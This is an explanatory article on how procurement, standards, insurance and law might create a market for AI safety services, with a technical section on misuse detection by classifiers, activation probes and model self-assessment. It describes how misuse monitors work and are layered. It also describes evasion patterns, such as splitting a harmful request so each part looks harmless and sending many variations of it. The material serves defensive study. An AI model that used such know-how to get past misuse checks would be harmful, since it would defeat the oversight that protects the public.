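# Buying AI safety: procurement rules, standards and the market for misuse detection, red teaming and threat modelling

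## What it means to buy AI safety

AI safety products and services are tools and expert work that organisations buy to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system less likely to cause harm. A company that runs a chatbot can license software that looks for users trying to use the chatbot for harm (misuse detection). It can also hire a team to attack the chatbot and report the faults (red teaming), or commission an analysis of who could use the chatbot to cause which harms, by what steps, and where a safeguard would stop them (threat modelling). A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful use or behaviour. These products and services are part of a wider trade that the British government calls AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system or its developer is trustworthy.

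The market for AI safety services is young, and it is unclear who will keep paying for them. One possible source of steady demand is procurement, the formal process by which an organisation, here mostly a government, chooses and contracts with suppliers. Governments buy a lot of software, so refusing to buy AI that hasn't been independently tested would create demand for testers. The other possible source is standards, which are published specifications of what a product, process or organisation must do, written so that an outsider can check whether it complies. People disagree about whether procurement and standards together can create lasting demand.

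### A safe product and a safety product

"Buying AI safety" can mean either buying an AI product with safety conditions attached or buying the safety work itself, such as a test, a monitoring tool or a report.

Buying an AI system can lead to a second purchase, of safety testing. Suppose a tax office buys a chatbot to answer questions from the public, and the contract requires an independent firm to red-team it before launch. The vendor cannot use its own staff, so it hires a testing firm and covers the fee out of the contract price. The clause creates new demand for red teaming only if the vendor would not have hired the firm anyway. Otherwise it just adds paperwork.

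Some evidence suggests that contracts work this way in practice. *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), a report for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 200 British sellers of software security and 50 sellers of AI security. Asked why clients were interested, most sellers cited protection against breaches, disruption and attacks through suppliers. Over half also cited regulation, and just under half cited contractual obligations. Larger software security firms cited contractual obligations more often, which the researchers read as a sign that clients had commitments to their own customers, as the chatbot vendor does. But these are sellers' accounts of their clients' motives, and the survey asked only sellers who had already reported strong interest from clients.

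Interviews for the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) also suggest that many organisations, especially small firms, may not spend on cyber security in general unless regulation or a customer's terms require it. Some interviewees who called for government mandates work for firms that would sell the required services, so this evidence deserves slightly less weight.

### Who buys, and what they have to lose

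AI developers, the companies that train the models, could lose customers and lawsuits if a model does serious harm, and perhaps the freedom to release the next one. They can do much of the safety work themselves. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the British government's first survey of the assurance market, found that developers were key buyers of assurance and also the largest group of sellers. But they need outsiders to provide independent assurance. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive.

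Companies that deploy AI, such as a bank that uses a rented model for customer service, risk leaked data, interrupted service and legal claims. But DSIT found that most users of assurance wanted to limit damage to their reputation and might not appreciate the other risks. Demand was strongest in finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where checks are already routine. Many firms also do not know what assurance is available. In an accompanying survey of British business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments but only 35% with red teaming.

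A government that buys AI risks a failed service or exposed records. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) notes that decisions in defence and security are high stakes. Unlike private buyers, a government also answers to the public for harm that AI does to people who never bought any.

An insurer that covers AI failures pays for its policyholders' losses, so it has a reason to ask for testing before it sets a premium. A fault in a widely used model is a particular concern because it could produce claims from hundreds of policyholders in the same week.

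### Procurement, step by step

The main difference between public procurement and ordinary shopping is that officials must write down what they want, and how they will choose, before they see the offers. Buying the tax office's chatbot would involve roughly these steps.

1. **Need.** Officials decide what problem they want solved. If nobody asks at this point what could go wrong, safety tends to arrive later as an extra cost.
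2. **Specification.** They describe what the product must do. "The chatbot must be safe" is useless here, because no one can check it. "An independent firm must test the chatbot before launch and after every change of model, and the vendor must hand over the results" can be checked. Officials can also cite a published standard and save themselves the drafting.
3. **Bids.** Vendors send in offers, with prices and supporting evidence. A vendor that expects to pay for testing adds the cost to its price, and can do so without fear if all its rivals face the same requirement.
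4. **Award criteria.** Officials compare the bids by rules they announced in advance. Safety can be a condition that every bidder must pass, or it can earn points. Points are weaker. If price counts for 60 points in 100 and safety for five, a vendor can give up all five and still win by being cheap.
5. **Contract clauses.** The winning vendor's promises become obligations. The clauses settle who sees the test report, how soon the vendor must repair a fault, and whether the office can stop paying or walk away.
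6. **Flowdown.** The vendor probably rents its model from a developer. A flowdown clause is a term that the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors, so that the developer too has to cooperate with the testers. Without it the duty stops at a vendor who may be unable to look inside the model at all.
7. **Monitoring.** After launch, officials check that the vendor is keeping its word. A test from March is weak evidence about a model that the developer replaced in June.

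For the market, the last two steps may matter most. A duty to test again after each change brings testing firms repeat sales, where a pre-launch test brings only one, and they can hire people on the strength of that income. Flowdown determines whether testers get the information they need. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan for supporting independent assurance firms, lists what they may need to see: training data, the algorithm and its parameters, records of changes, and documents on how the company manages the system. Companies often withhold such material to protect commercial secrets, or because they fear that sharing too much will weaken their security.

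### From a standard to a certificate

A contract clause is of little use unless someone can tell whether the vendor has met it, and a standard provides criteria for checking. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI.

The cheapest way for a vendor to show that it meets a standard is an attestation, its own signed statement that it does. An attestation takes an afternoon to produce, and its reliability depends on the vendor's honesty and the penalty for lying. Certification is stronger evidence because a third party examines the vendor and states that it meets the standard. However, a careless or friendly certifier can give certificates to anyone who pays. Accreditation addresses this problem by officially recognising that a certifier or auditor is competent and independent. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, does this.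 If the tax office asked for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a UKAS-accredited body, it would be relying on UKAS's judgement of the certifier and the certifier's judgement of the vendor.

This chain is still incomplete for AI. According to the UK government, in September 2025 UKAS was only piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued the existing certificates of skill in AI assurance. The government considered certifying the individuals who do assurance, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. Certifying a process takes time and money, and can lock in a method that the field is about to abandon. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported that a consortium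 to build the new profession started in June, in partnership with BCS, the chartered institute for IT. Its first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics, so a working certificate is probably some way off.

What a certificate covers also matters. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation's management, and a well-managed vendor can still sell a chatbot that helps a fraudster. The newer European standard EN 304 223 applies more directly to the product, setting baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It is voluntary, but sellers seem to use it. In DSIT's 2026 survey, 48% of AI security firms named it, unprompted, among the guidelines they work from.

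### Why buyers might buy too little

Economists have two standard reasons to doubt that companies will pay for safety work without rules, even when it is worth having, and both apply to AI.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a sale. Suppose a fraudster uses a company's chatbot to write convincing letters, and a pensioner loses her savings to one of them. She has no dealings with the company. Misuse detection might have saved her money, but the company would have had to pay for it, and the company loses little when she is robbed. It will buy some detection for its own reasons, but less than it would if it had to bear her losses.

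A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is the usual example, because the driver may never learn whether the part the mechanic replaced was fine. A red-teaming report that lists no serious faults presents the same problem, since the system may be sound or the testers may have been poor. Buyers who cannot tell the difference have little reason to pay more for a better team, so better teams have trouble staying in business.

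*Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a Frontier Economics study for the British government, gives a similar diagnosis. It identifies four barriers: sellers know more than buyers, the benefits spill over to others, the future of the AI market is uncertain, and firms fail to coordinate. Procurement rules mainly address the spillover, by making vendors pay for protection they would otherwise skip. Standards and certificates mainly address buyers' lack of information. Either could fall short without the other. For example, a vendor that is required to buy a test will sensibly buy the cheapest if it cannot or need not tell a good one from a bad one.

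### How large the market is

The most careful public measurement comes from DSIT, which used Frontier Economics' work to report in November 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employed about 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added. Gross value added is roughly a firm's sales minus the cost of the goods and services it buys, so it is smaller than turnover.

Only 84 of the 524 firms counted specialised in assurance, and they accounted for £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion total. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 "in-house adopters". The figures include consulting, training and advice on procedures as well as technical tools, but exclude charities, universities and other non-profit bodies. The total is therefore a poor measure of what customers pay independent testers, whom the UK government describes as a relatively small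 part of the market.

A later, much narrower count gives a better idea of the scale of the technical work. The UK government's 2026 cyber security analysis found 111 firms in the UK that openly sell security for AI systems. Thirty-two were specialists, with an estimated £69.4 million in revenue and 417 staff between them. About a fifth of the 111 advertised AI red teaming or penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in). The analysts could not separate what the larger firms earn from AI security from their other revenue, so total revenue from AI security is higher by an unknown amount.

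The projections need more caution than the count. Frontier Economics extended the previous five years' growth to project £6.53 billion by 2035, even if many of the present barriers remain. That is growth of about 18% a year from £1.01 billion in 2024. Ten months after DSIT published that projection, the UK government's roadmap raised it to "over £18.8 billion", on the condition that "barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". This would require growth of about 30% a year, and the roadmap gives no calculation. In a statement to Parliament, DSIT gave the same number as a maximum ("as much as £18.8 billion") rather than a minimum.

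The larger figure is conditional on the adoption of AI, not on any duty to buy assurance. DSIT calls assurance a derivative product, meaning that more use of AI should bring more use of assurance. That may happen, but companies could also adopt AI everywhere without paying for testing, in which case the market would not reach £18.8 billion. Commercial forecasts for the world market differ more than tenfold because they count different things. For example, the forecast of $276 billion by 2030 in the Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) covers alignment, security, auditing, authentication and risk management.

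## Four views on whether procurement can create a market for AI safety

Forecasts of a large assurance market depend on somebody having a reason to pay, and writers on AI policy disagree about who that will be. Some think public buyers can start the market by writing safety requirements into their contracts. Others expect private buyers, insurers and investors to start it. Several legal scholars doubt that anything short of a legal duty will work, and some government contractors think procurement is a poor way to carry out safety policy. A few of the people below hold parts of two of these views.

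### Public buyers can create the market

The case for public buyers starts with the seller's upfront costs. A firm that wants to sell a misuse-detection tool must build it and get it certified before it earns anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this costs $2 million and that each customer then brings in $50,000 more than it costs to serve. The firm needs 40 customers to break even. If it could find only 15, it would lose $1.25 million, so it doesn't build the tool, and those 15 companies cannot buy something they would have paid for.

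Now suppose the government requires 60 agencies to use a certified tool. A firm that wins all 60 contracts earns $3 million in revenue and makes a $1 million profit. It can then also serve the 15 private companies, since each adds another $50,000. The rule would give private buyers a product that their own demand was too small to support.

In symbols, entry pays if N × m ≥ F, where N is the number of customers a firm expects to win, m is the margin on each and F is the fixed cost. By this condition, two firms that split the 60 agencies evenly would each get 30 and lose $500,000. Even with the 15 private customers, they could not both break even, so the rule would support only one seller, which would face no competition. Doubt about the rule's future could also deter entry. Leaving private customers aside, a firm should enter only if it thinks the rule is at least two-thirds likely to survive,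 since it needs 40 customers to break even and two-thirds of 60 is 40.

The number of agencies can also differ from the number of customers. If all 60 agencies use the same four chatbots and the chatbot vendors pay for red teaming, the red team has four customers, while a monitoring tool that each agency must run for itself has 60.

In their Social Market Foundation briefing, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways describe much the same problem without the arithmetic. Firms do not know what regulators will require or which products will sell, and they hesitate to fund research while demand is weak. The authors recommend putting assurance standards into public procurement while the government spends three years preparing mandatory ones. They also recommend £50 million for "pull mechanisms", which pay out only when a firm reaches a set goal. One example is a £10 million prize for techniques that let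 an auditor confirm facts about a model without seeing private data. In the entry condition, procurement raises N, and a prize helps to cover F. The authors expect the mandatory standards to drive demand in the long run, as national emissions standards have driven investment in British climate technology.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a more demanding proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want governments to require an audit of the developer before buying AI for high-stakes sectors such as health and defence. Independent experts, with secure access to non-public information, would check the developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The contract would specify which risks the audit covers, what accreditation the auditor needs and how much assurance the audit must provide.

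They define four levels for that last item. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the fourth, they can rule out serious deception by the company. The first level matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. A government could therefore require the first level now and announce when it will require the second, which would give auditors a reason to hire.

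Brundage and colleagues present procurement as a middle course between an industry-wide mandate and doing nothing. They concede that it will probably not be enough, because some frontier developers do not sell to governments. Several of the authors work for organisations that test or insure AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, so they have some stake in the recommendation. But they argue for outside checks on auditors, which would make their own work harder.

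Defence may be the best place to try this. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, a briefing paper from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, expects defence organisations to dominate demand because of their large technology budgets. Several of its interviewees called outside assurance "critical" to defence, which lacks the staff to do it all itself. A large military buyer could also influence companies that never sell to it. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's contract requirements can become de facto rules and spread beyond military systems.

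The same interviews also give reasons for doubt. British intelligence agencies built their own assurance teams before there was much of an outside market, and they still do most of the work in-house. Much of the money for autonomous systems in British defence will not arrive until 2027. Suppliers hesitate to develop products when they cannot tell whether a contract will continue after the pilot. The Alan Turing Institute paper suggests multi-year public–private partnerships as a remedy. A five-year contract with ten agencies may be worth more to a firm considering a $2 million investment than a one-year pilot with 40. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) also urges the Ministry of Defence to grow a trusted market of suppliers and assurers.

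### Private buyers, insurers and investors will create it

Companies that use AI lose money when it fails, so they have reason to pay for safety. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that this self-interest can achieve much of what people expect from regulation. They point to insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence (the checks investors make before putting money into a company). Uncertainty about risk already holds back sales of AI, and some vendors have responded by offering unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses. This gives those vendors a clear reason to find faults before their customers do.

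The authors use a simple formula for what a risky AI project is worth to a company:

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average return the company expects, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ measures how much the company dislikes that variation. Suppose a bank expects a chatbot to earn $10 million, with σ at $6 million and λ at 1. Its risk-adjusted value is $4 million. A red team charges $1 million, and fixing the faults it finds cuts σ to $3 million. The fee lowers the expected return to $9 million, but the risk-adjusted value rises to $6 million, so the bank should hire the team.

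In general, the most the bank should pay is λ times the reduction in σ, which here is $3 million. This leaves out any rise in the average return from preventing failures. If enthusiasm for AI lowers the bank's λ to 0.2, the limit falls to $600,000 and the bank does not hire the red team. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that companies underestimate their own risk aversion during hype.

Insurers could correct some of this. A company can ignore a risk it has never priced, but an insurer has to estimate the risk to set a premium. It can charge less to a customer who takes precautions or refuse to cover one who does not. Tomei and colleagues give the example of commercial building owners who faced rising premiums and installed new roofs to get better terms. Cyber insurers similarly charge less to companies with good security and turn some others away. An AI insurer could ask for a red-teaming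 report in the same way. It would have its own money at stake in judging the report's quality, which might help customers who cannot judge it themselves.

Large companies can also impose conditions on their suppliers, as a government can. Walmart and Apple already do this for working conditions, environmental performance and product quality. If a few dozen banks asked every chatbot vendor for the same test, they could meet the entry condition without any agency's help. They would have to agree on the test first, because the fixed cost would recur for each different test.

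Tomei and colleagues therefore put most weight on standard disclosures, in which AI companies would report the same facts about their systems in the same format. Insurers, buyers and investors all need this information, and developers now hold most of it. But better information would not always raise demand for safety work. In their model, investors who lack it can be either too cautious or too bold. Disclosure should lead the bold ones to spend more on reducing risk, but it may reassure the cautious ones into spending less.

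The paper's case studies are encouraging but do not quite prove its argument. The video-call company Zoom hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, after its security came under criticism, and then introduced end-to-end encryption. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP's market value fell by $105 billion, and investors demanded fuller disclosure of its risks. In both cases the pressure followed a public failure that everyone could trace to the company. AI misuse can be harder to trace, because a fraud victim may never learn that a chatbot wrote the letter that deceived them, or which chatbot it was.

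The formula has the same gap, because E(X) counts the bank's returns but not other people's losses, unless someone adds them. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect society, and they include government procurement among the market forces they favour. They disagree with advocates of public buying mostly about how much private demand would appear without it.

### Only legal duties will create it

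The externality is probably largest for catastrophes. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, the damage could exceed everything its developer owns, so even a company that expected to be sued would have reason to spend too little on prevention. A procurement rule could correct this underspending, but only among vendors that want the government's business. A law can bind every developer above some threshold, whoever its customers are, which is why Brundage and colleagues discuss a general duty to be audited as a more comprehensive step than procurement.

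Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, objects instead that public buyers are the wrong people to enforce safety. In the Open Contracting Partnership's *Procuring AI is a risky activity* (2024), he compares buying AI with buying toys for a school. Toys can be dangerous, but the school isn't expected to test the paint itself. It relies on standards, independent laboratories and safety marks that others have set up. Public buyers of AI do not yet have this help, and he thinks it is unrealistic to expect them to act as "(mini) AI safety institutes".

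His reasons are that public buyers lack the technical skill and do not have a regulator's position, and that industry can easily step in with standards and quality checks that suit its own interests. His earlier briefing, the University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, adds that public buyers have a conflict of interest. A department that wants to automate its benefit checks, for example, has a reason to accept weak evidence that the system is safe. Procurement law also limits how precisely a buyer may prescribe a technology and requires the buyer to consider alternatives, although there are no agreed measures for comparing the alternatives.

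He thinks waiting for standards to mature would solve only part of the problem. A laboratory can test a paint without knowing which toy it will cover, but the hazards of an AI system depend on its use. A model that is harmless when drafting letters may do serious damage when used to decide whom to investigate for fraud. Buyers cannot simply rely on auditors either. In what economists call a "market for lemons", such as the one for used cars, buyers cannot tell good products from bad. If nobody can judge the auditors, requiring an audit replaces one such market with another.

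Sanchez-Graells therefore proposes an independent authority for AI in the public sector. It would certify industry standards before buyers could use them, write its own where industry's were inadequate, and license public bodies to deploy AI. The proposal addresses the conflict of interest well, because the department that wants the system would no longer decide whether it was safe enough. But the authority would cover only the public sector, so it would not reach a private company whose chatbot helps a fraudster. *Privatised border regulation, AI, MigTech and public procurement*, also by Sanchez-Graells, extends the same worry about industry capture to the EU's AI Act, so he clearly does not think that just any statute would be enough. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about the United States, calling regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly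 inadequate".

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. It argues that legislatures cannot write technical rules fast enough. Industry standards bodies can, but they are not accountable to voters for choices about matters such as discrimination. Under the proposed scheme, elected governments would choose the goals, and the private regulators would compete to find methods of achieving them.

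They work through the example of red teaming for biological weapons, which would go roughly as follows.

1. The government announces that it will license red-teaming companies, and sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one.
2. It appoints a group of experts to judge applicants. The test might be whether a company's methods justify high confidence that a model does not help terrorists or other non-state groups to produce dangerous toxins.
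3. Developers choose among the licensed companies and can switch. The companies compete on cost and efficiency, because the licence is supposed to fix the level of safety.
4. The experts keep checking the companies' work. A company that falls short can lose its licence.

This creates demand directly and could satisfy the entry condition with very few customers. Suppose there are five frontier developers and the government wants three competing red-teaming companies, each with a fixed cost of $2 million. The developers must cover $6 million between them, or $1.2 million each, plus the cost of the tests themselves. A company that trains frontier models could pay that, though few small vendors could.

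Competition among private regulators is harder to secure. It requires several regulators that each fear losing business, and Hadfield and Clark warn that a market with only two or three developers might not sustain them. A regulator might also win customers by being lenient. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX as cases in which governments relied on others to do the checking and failed to supervise them. They propose that the government measure results and revoke the licences of regulators that fall short. That seems workable for self-driving cars, because officials can count accidents. But officials cannot wait for a biological attack to judge a regulator, so in that case the scheme depends on whether the experts can recognise a good test.

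The scheme also requires governments willing to regulate, as the authors admit. Clark works at Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate. That could have made the proposal too lenient, although it would still oblige his employer to pay for testing that it can now decline.

### Procurement should not carry safety policy

On this view, procurement exists to get the government what it needs at a reasonable price, and every additional goal makes that harder. Contractors made this argument in detail in 2026, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, proposed a contract clause on large language models. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) came from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell commercial products and services to the government.

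Its main complaint is that the proposed clause would make contractors responsible for matters only the model's developer can settle, such as the model's neutrality, who can read the data and how the model reached its answers. Most contractors do not build models. They rent one and connect it to other software, or their staff use it to do the work. A large developer may refuse to change its standard terms for one small customer, and the contractor must then accept liability for the developer's decisions or decline to bid. If enough contractors decline, the government loses access to some of the best commercial products.

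This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to create a market through flowdown, because flowdown works only if developers accept the terms. Developers are more likely to accept them if they sell a lot to the government or if several governments ask for the same terms.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement also objects to the work involved. Contractors already report security incidents under several federal schemes, and the clause would require another notice within 72 hours. Taken literally, the clause could require a consultancy to log each time an employee uses an AI tool. It would also require models to be truthful, which no developer can guarantee. These duties would be expensive, might not make anyone safer, and could leave companies with less money for red teaming.

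Fixed costs of this kind fall hardest on small suppliers. If compliance costs $200,000, again an invented figure, that equals 2% of a $10 million contract but 40% of a $500,000 one. A large firm can absorb the cost, but a small one probably cannot. Tomei and colleagues, who favour procurement standards, accept that compliance costs can keep firms out and reduce competition. A rule meant to help young safety firms enter their market could therefore push young AI firms out of the procurement market.

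Open-weight models raise a further difficulty because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer may never learn that a contractor is using the model, and the contractor may have no contract with the developer through which to pass on a duty. The Professional Services Council, another contractors' association, told GSA that flowdown obligations for these developers were unworkable, asked for a phased timetable and warned of disproportionate burdens on small businesses (PSC 2026). A strict rule might thus favour closed models for reasons that have little to do with safety. Somebody could still test an open model, but the contractor would probably have to pay for the testing, and a rival using the same model would benefit for free.

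Other people start from the buyer's needs. A US defence department memorandum, quoted in a University of Oxford commentary, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who believes this will see a three-month audit as harmful to national security. An essay in Lawfare, prompted by the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, asks readers to imagine a future president who wants to stop using xAI's models because the company refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. That president would want the freedom to drop the company. But the same freedom lets a government drop a vendor for being too cautious, which makes procurement an unreliable basis for a safety market.

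The contractors' evidence deserves somewhat less weight because it comes from the companies that would bear the costs. Most of their objections are also about data ownership, reporting and liability, with little about misuse detection or red teaming. Many of the remedies they propose to GSA are drafting changes, such as limiting each duty to what the contractor controls, accepting commercially reasonable efforts and merging overlapping reports. Their comments are therefore stronger evidence against badly placed duties than against safety requirements in general. An audit that a developer commissions once and shows to every buyer would avoid many of the difficulties they describe.

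The contractors have support from Sanchez-Graells, even though he wants more regulation than they do. His University of Bristol briefing advises governments not to use procurement for digital industrial policy, and to buy only technology that has already been sufficiently tested. The Social Market Foundation's plan is close to what he warns against, because it uses public contracts partly to build a British industry.

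### The questions that divide them

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and history is one place to look for them. If earlier procurement rules produced testing firms that later found private customers, it is much more credible that 60 agencies can bring a product within reach of everyone else. If those firms disappeared when the rules changed, a law looks safer. Britain's record of pursuing social goals through procurement seems mixed, with some success in environmental protection, according to Jotwell's review of Sanchez-Graells's work.

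Procurement's effect on the market also depends on whether governments ask for safety when they buy AI. Under the entry condition, a rule counts only if agencies apply it, and a contract about data ownership creates no customers for a red team. Even a government that cares about safety may ask for a signed attestation instead of an independent test because it is quicker. Advocates of public buying need to show that officials request independent tests and keep requesting them after an election.

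Data on what private companies buy would help to decide between Tomei and colleagues and those who want legal duties. If companies already pay outsiders to look for ways their models could hurt strangers, the externality is smaller than economists would predict. If they pay mainly to protect their own data and avoid embarrassment, the market can grow quickly and still leave the worst harms unaddressed. The total size of the market would not show which is the case.

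Everyone who wants to create demand for AI safety needs a way to tell good safety work from bad. An agency has to choose a tester, an insurer has to decide which reports deserve a discount, and a licensing authority has to know when to revoke a licence. Leaving this judgement to a more expert body helps only if there is evidence for the experts to use.

The last question is whether a seller can find a price that covers careful work and that a buyer will accept. The example above assumed a margin of $50,000 per customer. Estimating what an attack that never happened would have cost is hard, and charging for the protection of people who are not customers is harder. If nobody can set such a price, a procurement rule may attract sellers without funding the work that matters most.

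## How misuse detection works and what a buyer gets

Misuse detection has to run for as long as people use an AI system, so it could bring a seller steadier income than a one-off test. Developers usually do it in stages. They write down which uses they forbid, screen all requests and answers using little compute, and examine whatever the screen flags more closely. They then search for patterns across conversations and pass what remains to human reviewers, who can clear or ban a user. Developers use what the reviewers learn to update the policy and the screens.

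### Deciding what counts as misuse

A misuse detector needs a definition of misuse, which is hardest to write where attackers and defenders do the same things. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a detector they built at Reflection AI, which develops language models. Their policy always allows defensive work, such as writing a patch, and always forbids stealing passwords or releasing a worm. It counts scanning a network for weaknesses as misuse only if the purpose is malicious.

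A language model applies the policy to each part of a conversation by working through a fixed chart of questions drawn from it. If the model's answers leave both verdicts possible, that part gets no label.

New products can also require new rules. Before launching a tool for operating computers, Claude's developer Anthropic found that the tool could help spammers. The company built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

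A buyer who uses a developer's detector also adopts the developer's misuse policy. A tax office may worry most about people who try to get other taxpayers' details from its chatbot, and a policy about weapons and hacking may barely cover that misuse.

### Screening with classifiers and probes

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories. For misuse detection, it typically gives each conversation a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people.

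Many classifiers are themselves language models, which makes them expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that checking everything with an equally capable model could double the cost of the service.

A probe is much cheaper. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers in place of the text. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

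p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The model has to compute h anyway, so only the last small calculation is extra. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

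One odd word can cause a probe to raise a false alarm, so Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic average the score over neighbouring tokens. But in a very long document, averaging can hide a few harmful lines. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens instead, because probes trained on short requests had done badly on long ones. Alfano and colleagues gave their probe a memory of earlier messages. Its score should rise at a harmful request, fall if the model refuses, and rise again if the model later complies, so that the operator can step in at the right moment.

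Another method that needs little computation is to have the model itself check for misuse, since it has already processed the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. After each answer, a short instruction prompts Claude to assess whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures don't count misuse that both Claude and the classifier missed. The assessment also happens after the answer is given, so it can't stop that answer.

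Suspicious conversations then go to a slower and more accurate check. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe. Requests below the lower one pass, requests above the upper one count as misuse, and a large language model classifies those in between. With about 8% of requests going to the large model, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or the model alone, although the margins of error were wide. In OpenAI's version, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier first checks only whether a conversation concerns a topic such as biology. If it does, a classifier that needs more computing power examines it.

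People who try to evade misuse checks often make a question or an answer look harmless by itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced separate checks on questions and answers with one that judges each answer alongside its question. Red-teamers then found serious gaps less than half as often per attempt, but the check needed 50% more computation.

### Why one screen is not enough

Because misuse is rare, even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and 1 in 100,000, or 100 in total, is misuse. A screen that catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent conversations would find 95 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, reviewing the flags would take about 1,680 hours a day, or 210 people working eight-hour shifts.

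A second check that keeps 90% of the real cases and only 2% of the false alarms would leave about 86 real cases and 200 false alarms a day. Reviewing them would take about 48 hours, or six people's working day. The second check would also miss nine or ten real cases a day, on top of the five that the screen missed.

In general, the share of flags that are real is

r × t / (r × t + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the rate of misuse, t the share of misuse that the detector catches and f the share of innocent conversations it wrongly flags. The screen alone gives just under 1%, and adding the second check raises this to about 30%. When r is this small, f matters far more than t for the workload. A perfect catch rate would add five real cases to the screen's output, whereas cutting f to 0.01% would remove 9,000 false alarms.

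The example assumes that the second check does not repeat the screen's mistakes. If both flag ordinary chemistry homework as a weapons request, far more than 2% of the false alarms would remain. Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence on this point. On attempted attacks, their probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Pairing the probe with a classifier also worked better than pairing two classifiers.

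Published false-alarm rates are often higher than 0.1%. At Zhang and colleagues' rate of 1%, 10 million conversations a day would produce 100,000 false alarms, so a priority score is useful. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold to flag up to 5% of innocent sessions, but they chose difficult sessions, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower.

The problem for a small buyer is that it might never notice a broken detector. A tax office with 10,000 conversations a day and the same rates would see about 31 real cases and 73 false alarms in a year after both checks, and reviewing them would take about 17 hours. If the detector broke for a month, the office would miss two or three real cases.

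### Linking, reviewing and acting

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one will work. The individual requests in a large espionage or extortion campaign can also look harmless.

Requests can be linked only if somebody stores them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had an agreement that it would keep nothing. Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed ways to link conversations without letting their own staff see them. A government faces the same conflict if it forbids vendors to keep data and also requires them to detect misuse.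 The contract needs to specify where the data will be stored and who may access it.

Under Anthropic's standard arrangement, a small group of approved reviewers can read flagged conversations to confirm misuse or dismiss false alarms. A tamper-proof log records each time they read one.

The mildest response is to refuse one answer. The system can also pass the request to a less capable model. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that this happened to some of the hardest tasks on Claude Fable 5. A company can go further and suspend or ban the user, or tell the authorities. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic reported 5,005 items in the second half of 2025.

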